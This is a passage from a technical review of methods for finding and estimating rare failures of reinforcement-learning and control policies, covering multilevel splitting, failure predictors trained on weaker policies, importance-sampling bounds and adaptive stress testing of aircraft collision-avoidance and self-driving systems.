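| MountainCar | 16 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |
| Racing policy 1 | 25 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing policy 2 | 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

Multilevel splitting did very well on the mathematical function and on the rockets, which used conventional control laws. On the three neural network policies, it was either slightly better than random testing or worse, even though it had a continuous score. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the failures occupied a thin, sharply curved region of starting conditions, which small random moves explored poorly.

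Other driving results are more encouraging. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercially available driver-assistance system, with an adaptive search that Corso and colleagues class as multilevel splitting. The search estimated a failure rate of one per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods needed.

### Separate kinds of failure

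A policy may fail in several unrelated ways, which is a particular problem for the cross-entropy method if its proposal has a single peak. Suppose the robot falls when it leans more than 4.44 standard deviations either forwards or backwards, which gives the same $p$ as before. About half of the worst 10% then lean each way, so their average lean is close to zero, and a bell-curve proposal of fixed width barely moves.

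If the score or the random samples happen to favour forward leans, the proposal may concentrate on forward falls alone. A backward fall would then appear about once in $10^{19}$ episodes. The importance sampling estimate is still unbiased in theory, but in practice it would be about half of $p$ every time. A wider bell curve would include both kinds of fall, but it would waste many episodes on the safe leans between them, and this waste grows quickly with the number of variables.

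Trained policies can fail in distinct ways. Sinha and colleagues found that one of their two racing policies failed on two distinct groups of tracks, while the other failed on only one group. Diffusion models, which can represent distributions with several peaks, have since outperformed the cross-entropy method at sampling such failures.

Subset simulation can follow several kinds of failure at once because its population can split into groups, but it can also lose a group early. Suppose it keeps the worst-scoring tenth of the first batch, and each episode kept has a 1% chance of being near a second kind of failure. If 100 episodes are kept, there is a 37% chance that none of them is near that second kind.

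### Building a robustness score

A miss distance is enough for a simple safety rule. For more complicated rules, Corso and colleagues describe temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how quantities change over time. One of their examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. If $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the two separations, the rule gives the score

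$$\min_t\,\max\big(d_h(t)-500,\; d_v(t)-100\big).$$

The score uses the larger term at each moment, because the aircraft are safe if either separation is sufficient. It then takes the minimum over the episode, which is the value at the most dangerous moment. A negative score means the aircraft broke the rule.

The score is easy to compute, but it may rank situations poorly by danger. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 600 feet apart score 100, as do two aircraft with one 200 feet directly above the other. Yet the first pair is 20% beyond the horizontal limit, while the second is at twice the vertical limit. Corso and colleagues warn that quantities with large values can dominate the score. Rescaling helps, but it requires knowing the range of each quantity in advance.

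The choice of score also affects which failures a search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the car. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its front and back are, so a sideswipe produced a lower score than a head-on or rear-end crash. The events ranked as most dangerous therefore included many sideswipes, whether or not these were the most harmful crashes.

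A score can also lead the search away from failures. Suppose the score is the humanoid's lowest head height, and deep crouches are stable but a twisted upright pose makes it trip. The first level would consist mostly of crouches, and later levels would contain deeper crouches that don't end in a fall either. The twisted poses that lead to falls qualify for every level, but similar poses that end safely do not, so the population has no gradual route to the falls. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) argues more generally that subset simulation extrapolates from its early levels, and calls for ways to check the assumptions this involves.

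### The binary-signal argument

Uesato and colleagues did not run the cross-entropy method or subset simulation on their policies. They explained that with a binary failure signal "these approaches would not work well". Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Classical methods improve by ranking episodes on a continuous score.
2. The tests of the humanoid produce only a binary failure signal.
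3. Without a ranking, the methods can learn only from actual failures, which occur once in 110,000 episodes.
4. Fitting a useful proposal requires many failures, and therefore far more than the 300,000 or so episodes used in training.
5. The tester therefore has to learn from weaker policies, which fail more often.

The claim about ranking is correct for both methods, as the stalled examples show. The signal is binary because the researchers chose to make it so. The humanoid's training reward was already proportional to its head height, which is a continuous score, and for the driving task they could have used the distance to the wall. The paper reports no test of whether head height would have guided a search to the falls. The score might have been little better than a binary one if most safe episodes have nearly the same lowest head height, or if the ranking mostly reflects crouching.

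If the signal really is binary, the cross-entropy method offers no advantage over random testing for finding a single humanoid failure, because random testing must find that failure before the method has any data to fit. Fitting a bell curve over the angles of 21 joints takes at least 22 failures before its widths and correlations are all defined, and collecting that many would take about 2.4 million random episodes.

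The argument is much weaker for the driving task, where the median policy crashed about once in 1,000 episodes. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would produce around 100 crashes. Even with a binary signal, a tester could fit a rough proposal distribution over the 12 numbers that describe a track using fewer episodes than the roughly 270,000 used for training.

Uesato and colleagues conclude that learning from weaker policies is "essential", but their reasoning supports this only for very rare failures with no informative score. The highway experiments show that a continuous score can make the cross-entropy method useful at failure rates close to the humanoid's, though the MountainCar and racing results show that such a score may not be enough for subset simulation. A fair test on the humanoid would run both methods with head height as the score and count every episode they used.

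## Failure predictors learned from weaker policies

The humanoid policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes fell much more often earlier in its training. Uesato and colleagues used those earlier falls to train a failure predictor, a model that estimates how likely the policy is to fail from a given initial condition. The predictor takes little compute to run, so a tester can score thousands of initial conditions and simulate only the most dangerous ones. This "continuation approach" cut the average number of episodes needed to find a humanoid fall from 110,000 to 33. The approach works only if the final policy fails in much the same situations as the weaker ones did.

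### Training on earlier failures

The data come from the training run. For each episode, the tester records the initial condition $x$, whether the policy failed, and a short description $\theta$ of the policy at that moment. In the driving task, $\theta$ was the fraction of training completed. For the humanoid, $\theta$ also included a noise level, because the learning algorithm explored by running copies of the policy with different amounts of random noise in their actions.

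The predictor $\hat f(x,\theta)$ estimates the chance of failure from both inputs. To test the final policy, the tester sets $\theta$ to the values for the end of training and no added noise. Uesato and colleagues left out the beginning of training, when the policies failed very often, and kept the last 150,000 episodes for driving and 200,000 for the humanoid.

They use a simplified model to explain why this could work. Suppose the true chance of failure is a product, $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how hard the initial condition is and $h$ measures how weak the policy is. If an earlier policy fails 100 times as often as the final one, it provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The predictor may still get $h$ badly wrong for the final policy, but this does no harm because it multiplies every score by the same factor. That factor doesn't change the ranking of initial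 conditions, and it cancels out of the importance weights.

For driving, the predictor was a small neural network. Humanoid falls were scarcer, so there the researchers used a model that looks up the 32 most similar cases in the training data and computes

$$\hat f = \frac{b+\sum_{\text{falls}} w_i}{2b+\sum_{\text{all}} w_i}.$$

The closer a case is to the new one, the larger its weight $w_i$, and $b$ is a learned constant. If no case in the data is close, all the weights are near zero and the score approaches one half. An unfamiliar pose is therefore scored as dangerous, so the tester is more likely to try it.

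### From scores to tests

A learned predictor may misjudge which initial condition is the most dangerous, so Uesato and colleagues do not run a single one again and again. They use a looser rule:

1. Draw $n$ initial conditions from the operating distribution.
2. Run an episode from the one with the highest score.
3. If the policy does not fail, draw a fresh set and repeat.

They set $n$ to 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid.

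To estimate the failure probability $p$, the tester also has to sample the less dangerous cases. The procedure draws an initial condition from the operating distribution and accepts it with probability $\hat f(x)^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is normally ½. Rejected draws cost almost nothing because the tester never runs them. After $T$ accepted episodes, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar a\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c(x_t,Z_t)}{\hat f(x_t)^{\alpha}},$$

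where $\bar a$ is the average of $\hat f(x)^\alpha$ over a much larger set of draws. This is importance sampling with weights $\bar a/\hat f(x)^\alpha$. As long as the scores stay above zero, errors in the predictor affect how much the estimate varies but do not bias it. A larger $\alpha$ concentrates the tests on the highest scores, and a smaller one spreads them out.

### Why the square root

The choice of ½ comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. Each episode contributes $U = w(x)\,c(x,Z)$, whose average is $p$ under any valid proposal $q$. The variance therefore depends only on the average of $U^2$. Because $c$ is either 0 or 1, $c^2 = c$, and averaging over the uncontrolled randomness $Z$ replaces $c$ with the true chance of failure $f(x)$:

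$$\mathbb{E}[U^2] = \int \frac{p_X(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}\,dx \;\ge\; \left(\int p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx\right)^2.$$

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with equality only when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root appears because a yes-or-no outcome with a small probability $f$ has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt f$. A pose that is 100 times as likely to lead to failure as another should therefore get ten times as many tests, relative to how often each occurs.

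To see how this affects the amount of testing needed, suppose that 1% of initial conditions lead to failure with probability 0.01, and the rest with probability 0.000001. The overall probability of failure, $p$, is then about 101 in a million.

| Task | Random testing | Best possible choice of tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | 9,900 episodes | 100 episodes | 99-fold |
| Estimate $p$ with 20% relative error | 248,000 episodes | 9,700 episodes | 26-fold |

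The search can use just the dangerous 1%, but the best estimator runs half its episodes on the other 99%, even though only 1% of failures occur there. If it tested that 99% much less, a rare failure there would get a very large weight and distort the estimate.

Search generally gains more from a failure predictor than estimation does. Let $M$ be the highest chance of failure from any initial condition. The best search is then $M/p$ times as fast as random testing. Because $f \le \sqrt{M}\sqrt{f}$, its average $p$ is at most $\sqrt{M}$ times the average of $\sqrt{f}$. The saving in estimation is close to $p$ divided by the square of the average of $\sqrt{f}$, so it cannot exceed about $M/p$. Estimation can gain more when some initial conditions make failure nearly certain, because a perfect predictor could then remove almost all the variance.

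### Results on driving and the humanoid

Uesato and colleagues tested five policies for each task. To measure how many episodes it takes to find a failure, they ran each policy for 5 million random episodes and 20,000 episodes chosen with the predictor. They also tested replay, a simple alternative that reruns the initial conditions that caused failures in training, starting with the least noisy copies of the policy and the most recent failures. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, and the number needed to estimate $p$ to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

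| Task and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Search: random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Search: replay of training failures | no failures reproduced | 10,000 |
| Search: failure predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimation: random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimation: failure predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure in even the hardest humanoid policy took 56 episodes with the predictor, while the easiest took 60,000 with random testing. The predictor helped less with estimating failure rates, as the theory predicts, reducing the number of episodes needed about 14-fold in driving and 34-fold for the humanoid. The same estimator identified the more robust policy in the ranking experiment described earlier.

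The predictor reduced search time by less than it reduced the number of episodes. Finding a humanoid fall took 77 hours with random testing and 6 minutes with the predictor, which is about 770 times faster, with 3,100 times fewer episodes. Each predictor-guided test took roughly 11 seconds instead of 2.5, presumably because the predictor first had to score 10,000 poses. Training the predictor took another 70 minutes, which lowers the overall speedup to 61-fold for one search. In driving, the search time fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, a 27-fold speedup when the 5 minutes of predictor training are included.

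The researchers did not tune $n$ to get these results. When they varied it afterwards, more selective searches did better:

| Initial conditions scored per test | Driving: episodes to failure | Humanoid: episodes to failure |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the original $n$ | 23 | 173 |
| The original $n$ | 5 | 33 |
| Ten times the original $n$ | 3 | 11 |

Even the least selective humanoid search was more than 600 times as efficient as random testing. The search improved steadily as it became more selective, which suggests that the predictor ranks poses well even among those it rates most likely to cause failure. Errors in that ranking would eventually make a more selective search worse.

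These figures give a rough idea of how concentrated the falls are. If the top-ranked of 1,000 poses leads to a fall once in 173 episodes, the most dangerous 0.1% of poses account for around 60% of all falls. The same calculation with 10,000 poses puts about a third of falls in the top 0.01%. A highly selective search is quick because it stays within this small group, but it would rarely find falls that start from other poses.

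### Do weak and strong policies fail alike?

The replay results directly test the main assumption. For the median humanoid policy, poses that had caused falls in training caused another fall about once in 10,000 episodes, eleven times the rate for ordinary poses. The weaknesses of earlier policies therefore persisted to some degree, but the final policy had learned to handle nearly all of the poses that had caused those earlier falls. For one of the five policies, none of the old poses caused a fall, so the search had to use random testing instead.

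The predictor needed about 300 times fewer episodes than replay because it could identify new poses that resembled many old failures. It was also useful in driving, where replay was no use because fewer than 20 of the tracks that caused crashes could have occurred in the test. The driving policies had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the operating distribution, so the predictor learned from harder tracks as well as from weaker policies.

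This evidence comes from two tasks, and in both the tested policy was the final policy from the training run that supplied the data. Some failures may have no counterpart earlier in training. For example, a humanoid might learn a faster way to regain its balance that fails from poses that earlier, weaker policies handled safely. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

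Such a mismatch usually only wastes effort when a tester is searching for failures, because any failure found is real. Estimating the failure rate is riskier, because a predictor that misses one kind of failure can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

### A confident underestimate

Suppose the final policy can fall from twisted poses and from crouched poses. Earlier policies fell only from twisted poses, so the predictor gives crouched poses the same score as safe poses, one in 100 million. The tester runs 10,000 episodes using the square-root proposal.

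| Pose | Share of operating distribution | Predicted chance of a fall | True chance of a fall | Test episodes | Expected falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Crouched | 0.1% | 0.000001% | 3% | 5 | 0.15 |
| All others | 99.8% | 0.000001% | 0 | 4,990 | 0 |

The estimates average out to the true failure probability, 40 in a million, but almost none of them is close to it. There is an 86% chance that the test contains no falls from a crouch, in which case the estimate is about 10 in a million with a standard error of 1.4. That is a quarter of the true value, but the tester has seen 50 falls and has no obvious reason to doubt the result. In most of the remaining tests, a single crouched fall has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 210 in a million, roughly five times the true value.

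Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling can underestimate the risk without the usual diagnostics detecting it. They use a neural network to learn the set of failures and aim for accurate bounds on the failure probability.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their experiments show good coverage, because missing a group of failures would have made the estimates vary wildly. That is reasonable evidence for the policies they tested. But they could check their estimates only because they had also run 20 million random humanoid episodes, which a tester would normally want to avoid. The factor-of-three target is also loose, since an estimator could miss more than half of all failures and still meet it. The predictor still beat random testing when they varied this tolerance.

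They also point out that predictors trained on weaker policies usually overestimate the risk, and that the humanoid predictor gives unfamiliar poses high scores. Neither tendency protects against the crouched falls in the example. Earlier policies had met crouched poses many times and stood up safely, so the predictor's training data supports a low score.

### Three safeguards

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside the predictor as a safeguard. The tester uses the random estimate if random testing finds at least several failures, and the predictor's estimate otherwise. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. In the example, though, 10,000 random episodes would produce 0.4 falls on average, and the tester would need about 100,000 to expect four. Until random testing finds several falls, the tester would use the predictor's estimate, which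 is wrong in this example.

Another safeguard is to mix in the operating distribution, as described earlier, which limits the importance weights. This matters most if the predictor scores some failures so close to zero that the tester would almost never sample them. In the example, the largest weight was already only 2, and drawing 10% of the episodes from the operating distribution would raise the number of crouched episodes only from about 5 to 5.5. Limiting the weights reduces the damage from a surprise failure, but it does not make the tester much more likely to see one.

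The third safeguard is to report an upper limit that holds for a finite number of tests. Dietrich and colleagues proved such a limit for proposals with bounded weights. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,w_{\max}\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight. The last term allows for failures that the test did not happen to include, and it remains even if the observed results barely vary.

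For the typical test in the example, this formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 1,740 in a million. Unlike the naive confidence interval, this limit is valid, but it is more than 40 times the true failure probability. 10,000 random episodes without a fall would give a limit of 300 in a million. The formula's last term alone would stay above the true failure probability until the tester had run about 430,000 episodes.

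The formula is more useful for common failures. Dietrich and colleagues applied it to a simulated quadrotor that violated its height limits in about 1.37% of runs. With a million simulations and a one-in-a-million chance of error, importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% for random testing. The learned failure region missed some failures, but the limit still held because the proposal included the operating distribution. Their other test used an adaptive cruise control system with a true failure rate of about one in 118.

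### Searching the predictor's scores

Later researchers have kept the predictor but replaced Uesato and colleagues' search method. Indago, a tool described by Biagiola and Tonella (2023) in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, starts from one initial condition and changes it step by step to increase the predicted chance of failure, instead of choosing the best of many random draws. It uses the predictor's gradient to decide which number to change and in which direction. Because the predictor is a small neural network, this doesn't require differentiating through a simulator.

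Biagiola and Tonella tested policies for parking a car, walking with a humanoid body and driving from camera images. Each search method proposed 100 initial conditions per run. In the two tasks with random outcomes, an initial condition counted as a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of ten episodes. The table shows the average number of failures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
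|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random draws | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

The two Indago versions shown here began from initial conditions that had caused failures in training. Hill climbing improves one candidate at a time, while the genetic algorithm combines and alters a whole population. The genetic algorithm found more failures, but hill climbing found more varied ones. In Parking, taking the best of many draws found failures in only one of two clusters of initial conditions, whereas hill climbing found failures in both. Missing a cluster in this way would also mislead an estimator.

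The comparison does not show that Indago would beat the original method on very rare failures. Random testing found about one failure in 100 attempts here, and the predictors had much less data. Training lasted only 7,000 to 11,000 episodes and left roughly 200 to 270 failures after the researchers discarded the early ones. On held-out parking data, only 24% of the cases the predictor labelled as failures were failures, and it caught 17% of all failures. The predictor still raised the number of failures found from 1 to 13.

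Replaying old failures did better than either version of Indago in Parking, but no better than random testing on the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella then trained new policies in simpler environments so that replay would be less effective. On these policies, replay found one or two failures per run in each task, while Indago, starting from random initial conditions, found three.

Training the predictor on a continuous score gave better results, because the predictor could then learn from near misses. For the humanoid, the score measured how close the height of its abdomen came to the limits that defined a fall, and the number of failures found rose from 3 to 12. In driving, the score was the car's distance from the centre of the track, and the number rose from 3 to 10. Results for parking did not improve. The score there was episode length, which can be high simply because the car starts far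 from its space. The humanoid result gives some support to the idea that body height could also have guided a search in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, although the falls there were far rarer.

### Predicting failure from a whole episode

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, which trains a failure predictor on episodes from the agent's training and random runs of the final policy. STARLA favours later training episodes because they are more likely to match the final policy's behaviour. The predictor groups states in which the policy's estimated reward for each action is similar, and predicts the chance of failure from which groups appear in an episode.

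A genetic algorithm uses this estimate, along with low reward and the policy's uncertainty about its actions, to build new episodes. It cuts two episodes at states from the same group and joins the pieces. Because the joined episode might be impossible, the tester replays it at the end. If the policy chooses a different action from the one in the episode, the tester replaces the policy's observation with the recorded one and checks whether it then chooses the expected action. Some failures therefore depend on altered observations, although these were usually similar to the originals.

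With the same number of test episodes, STARLA found 2,367 failures in Cart-Pole, a pole-balancing task, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In a version of MountainCar, it found 466, compared with 390. Its advantage was about 25% in Cart-Pole and 11% in MountainCar when the random runs it needs to get started are counted.

Neither task tests the search for rare failures. The policies failed in about a third of Cart-Pole episodes and 13% of MountainCar episodes under random testing, and Zolfagharian and colleagues expect real systems to fail much less often. The predictor was 97% to 99% accurate, but its input covers the whole episode, including states close to the failure, which makes its task much easier than predicting a fall from the starting pose alone.

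### Learning from the current policy

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a failure predictor on the current policy's own successes and failures instead of those of weaker policies. Their "criticality world model" is a small network that outputs a risk score and, despite its name, does not simulate the future. The score ranks situations but is not a calibrated probability. The researchers use it to choose training scenarios for a specialist policy, giving every candidate scenario a minimum chance of selection. A switch then chooses between the specialist and the original policy, usually according to the predicted risk.

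The table compares this system with one trained on randomly chosen scenarios, using the same kind of switch.

| Task | Original failure rate | Random scenarios | High-risk scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 0.036% | 0.034% | 0.015% |
| Robot arm under external forces | 5.84% | 3.27% | 2.08% |
| LIBERO manipulation benchmark | 1.87% | 1.68% | 1.40% |
| RoboTwin manipulation benchmark | 14.40% | 14.00% | 13.30% |
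| Physical robot moving a banana | 11.15% | 8.53% | 3.72% |

The advantage in the first two rows is partly due to more rounds of training. When both robot-arm systems had trained for 12 rounds, the failure rates were 2.34% and 3.36%. On LIBERO, the uncertainty interval for the difference between the systems includes zero. The physical result comes from 50 trials, but their importance weights were so unequal that He and colleagues calculate they were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted trials.

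These results suggest that a tester does not need weaker policies when the current one still fails fairly often. The LIBERO predictor was trained on 40,000 scenes, which would include about 750 failures at the original policy's failure rate. The median humanoid policy would more likely than not complete the same number of episodes without a fall. For a policy that reliable, the tester has to get failures from another source, such as earlier versions of the policy or, in some work on language models, deliberately less aligned models.

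## Adversaries that act throughout an episode

Some policies fail only after a particular sequence of disturbances, such as two gusts in quick succession. No initial condition makes such a sequence likely, so a tester who chooses only the initial condition gains little over random testing. If the tester can control the environment at every step, they can use reinforcement learning to train a second agent, called an adversary, to produce disturbances that make the policy fail.

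### Why the starting point is not enough

Consider an invented robot that takes three steps, always from the same upright pose. At each step there is an 89.8% chance of no push, a 5% chance each of a gentle push to the left or right, and a 0.1% chance each of a hard push to the left or right. The robot falls after any hard push, or after two gentle pushes in a row in the same direction. It recovers from everything else.

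This robot falls in 1.57% of episodes. Given only the starting pose, a failure predictor gives every episode the same score, so it cannot speed up the search. More generally, the chance of failure $f(x)$ from an initial condition is an average over everything that might happen afterwards. If later disturbances determine the outcome, $f(x)$ is low everywhere.

The tester could treat the whole sequence of pushes as one long initial condition. But with five options per step, the number of possible sequences grows from 125 for three steps to about $10^{35}$ for 50 steps. Reinforcement learning makes this search easier because the best next push depends mainly on the robot's current state. The adversary can therefore use what it learns in one episode in every other episode that passes through a similar state.

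### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the most likely path to failure. They want likely failures because, as noted earlier, a tester can nearly always force some failure. If $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the natural probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $E$ is the set of failure states, the objective is

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} d(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

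Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the method replaces the product with a sum of logarithms and the constraint with a penalty:

$$r = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in failure} \\ -m & \text{if it ends without failure} \\ \log d(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a constant of zero or more, and $m$ is the miss distance, which serves as the robustness score.

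For the robot, let $R_E$ be 0. Let the penalty for a safe episode be 20 if nothing pushed the robot and 10 if a gentle push unbalanced it. Suppose the adversary gently pushes the robot to the left twice, earning $\log 0.05$, or about −3, each time. The robot then falls, which adds 0, so the total is −6. The table compares this with three other episodes.

| Pushes | Probability | Sum of log-probabilities | Final reward | Total |
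|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in three steps | 72% | −0.3 | −20 | −20.3 |
| None, gentle left, none | 4% | −3.2 | −10 | −13.2 |
| Hard left | 0.1% | −6.9 | 0 | −6.9 |
| Gentle left, gentle left | 0.25% | −6.0 | 0 | −6.0 |

The adversary gets more reward for unbalancing the robot than for leaving it alone, and still more for knocking it over. It gets more for knocking the robot over with two gentle pushes than with one hard push, because the two gentle pushes are 2.5 times as likely.

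This ranking depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for an undisturbed episode were 5 instead of 20, its total would be −5.3, and the adversary would do best by never pushing the robot. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between the rewards for failing and safe episodes has to be large enough. They also allow a large constant penalty where no miss distance is available, but the adversary then gets no credit for a near miss. A binary failure signal causes the same difficulty for the cross-entropy method.

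*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) argues that the most likely failure is worth knowing because no other failure is more likely. This limits the probability of each failure, but not the probability of all failures combined. The robot's most likely fall has a probability of 0.25%, but the robot falls more than six times as often.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

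Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They received the prototypes as compiled programs with a hidden internal state, so their adversary could not observe that state or set disturbances directly. Instead, at each step it chose a seed, a number that fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same episode, so the list of seeds so far can represent the state.

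To choose seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which works as follows:

1. Start at the beginning of the episode and repeatedly follow the seed $x$ with the highest value of $Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\log N(s)/N(s,x)}$. Here $Q$ is the average reward collected after choosing that seed, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new random seed at a state only while the number already tried there is below $kN(s)^\alpha$. Without this limit, the search would keep trying new seeds and never learn which are good.
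3. On reaching a state that is new to the tree, finish the episode with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and store the episode if it is the best so far.

With the settings for two-aircraft encounters, a search of 2,000 episodes tries at most about 320 seeds for the first step. Each new seed produces a random disturbance from the natural distribution, so tree search can only select among these draws.

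The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. A near-collision meant breaking the 500-by-100-foot separation rule described earlier. Using 2,000 simulated episodes per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, or one failing encounter per 11,000 or so episodes. Using 1,000 episodes per encounter, it found them in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, or one per 4,000 episodes. The starting positions were chosen because they were likely to lead to trouble. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random testing found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

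Many of these failures required pilots to behave very strangely. Some pilots manoeuvred against the advice for several seconds before obeying it. Others were flying level and suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are even rarer in reality than in their model, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Rewarding likely disturbances keeps failures realistic only if the model of those disturbances is accurate.

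One pattern in the three-aircraft tests was more useful. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. They then followed identical instructions and drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side with the same seeds, and rewarded the adversary for making one fail but not the other. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. ACAS X alone failed on 28 paths, and TCAS alone on 39. Paths from the same encounter can be nearly identical, so the number of encounters is a better guide. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters, and the 39 came from 22. Both comparisons agree with evidence from random testing that ACAS X is safer, but they don't measure how much safer it is.

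### Pedestrians and deep reinforcement learning

A neural network can replace the search tree. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) trained one to control pedestrians at a crossing as a simulated car approached. For each pedestrian, the network set two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's sensor readings. It takes the simulator's state and outputs a bell curve over disturbances, which can concentrate on a particular disturbance, but unlike tree search, it needs access to that state.

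The table shows the number of simulator steps each method used and the reward of the path it found. A reward closer to zero means the disturbances were less unusual.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m back | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
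| Two pedestrians | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues report that deep learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search. But they multiplied tree search's average step count by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. The table leaves out that factor. Without it, deep learning used 16% and 6% as many steps as tree search in the two harder scenarios, and 43 times as many in the easiest. Even with it, deep learning used 43% as many steps in the easiest scenario, so the claim does not hold there.

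Deep learning found less unusual paths than tree search in all three scenarios. Part of the reason is that tree search used a single seed to set every disturbance at once, so it could not remove small sensor errors that contributed nothing to the crash. Recalculating tree search's rewards without those errors gave −71, −15 and −104, which are still worse than deep learning's.

The reward was only a proxy for probability. The adversary lost $\log(1+M)$ for a disturbance $M$ standard deviations from normal. The penalty is 1.4 for one disturbance of three standard deviations and 2.1 for three disturbances of one standard deviation each, so the reward favors the single large disturbance. Under the bell curve that the researchers assumed, the three small disturbances are about 20 times as likely. The paths the adversary found are therefore not necessarily the most likely ones. The later formulation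 recommends a reward based on the log-probability, which avoids this problem.

Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian in two of the three scenarios, because the pedestrian turned and walked into the car. These are not valid failures, and they give the car's designers nothing to fix. The other scenario revealed a real defect in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road and so had too little time to brake for one who kept walking from four metres back. The researchers suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame.

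Training an adversary in a detailed simulator can take a lot of computation. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) first found a collision in a cruder simulator and then adapted it to the detailed one. Training began ten steps before the recorded crash and moved to an earlier starting point each time the adversary caused a failure. In three versions of the crossing, this took 2,750 to 15,230 steps in the detailed simulator, compared with about 45,000 when training from scratch. The crude simulator added 25,600 to 112,000 steps, and in two of the three versions the combined total was higher than when training from scratch. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a step in the crude simulator takes much less computation than one in the detailed simulator.

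### Collapse onto one failure

An adversary rewarded for finding the most likely failure gets no extra reward for finding others. In the robot example, it could learn to push left twice and never discover that two pushes to the right work just as well. Lipkis and Agogino explain in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that with enough training, all the best paths become minor variations of one another. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the search can also settle on a failure that is only the best among similar ones.

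Lipkis and Agogino also warn against treating the path's score as a measure of risk. The value of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ that Lee and colleagues gave one near-collision is a probability density for one exact path. It leaves out the slightly different paths that also end in a near-collision, so its small size doesn't show that near-collisions are unlikely. The density also depends on the units. Measuring a one-dimensional disturbance in centimetres instead of metres divides it by 100 at each step, or by $10^{100}$ over 50 steps.

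They address this by training a neural network from many random starting points, so that it learns the most likely failure from each. They then sample disturbances near the ones the network chooses and use importance weights to estimate the failure probability $p$ from the results.

Lipkis and Agogino tried this on a simulated aircraft that drifts in gusty wind and can miss the runway on either side. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so its exact failure probability is known to be $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training episodes and 10 million test episodes, the estimate was $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.38 \times 10^{-13}$. Random testing would take about 2.5 trillion episodes to produce one failure. The estimate is close for such a rare event, but the task is very simple, and they report that partly trained adversaries consistently underestimate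 the risk.

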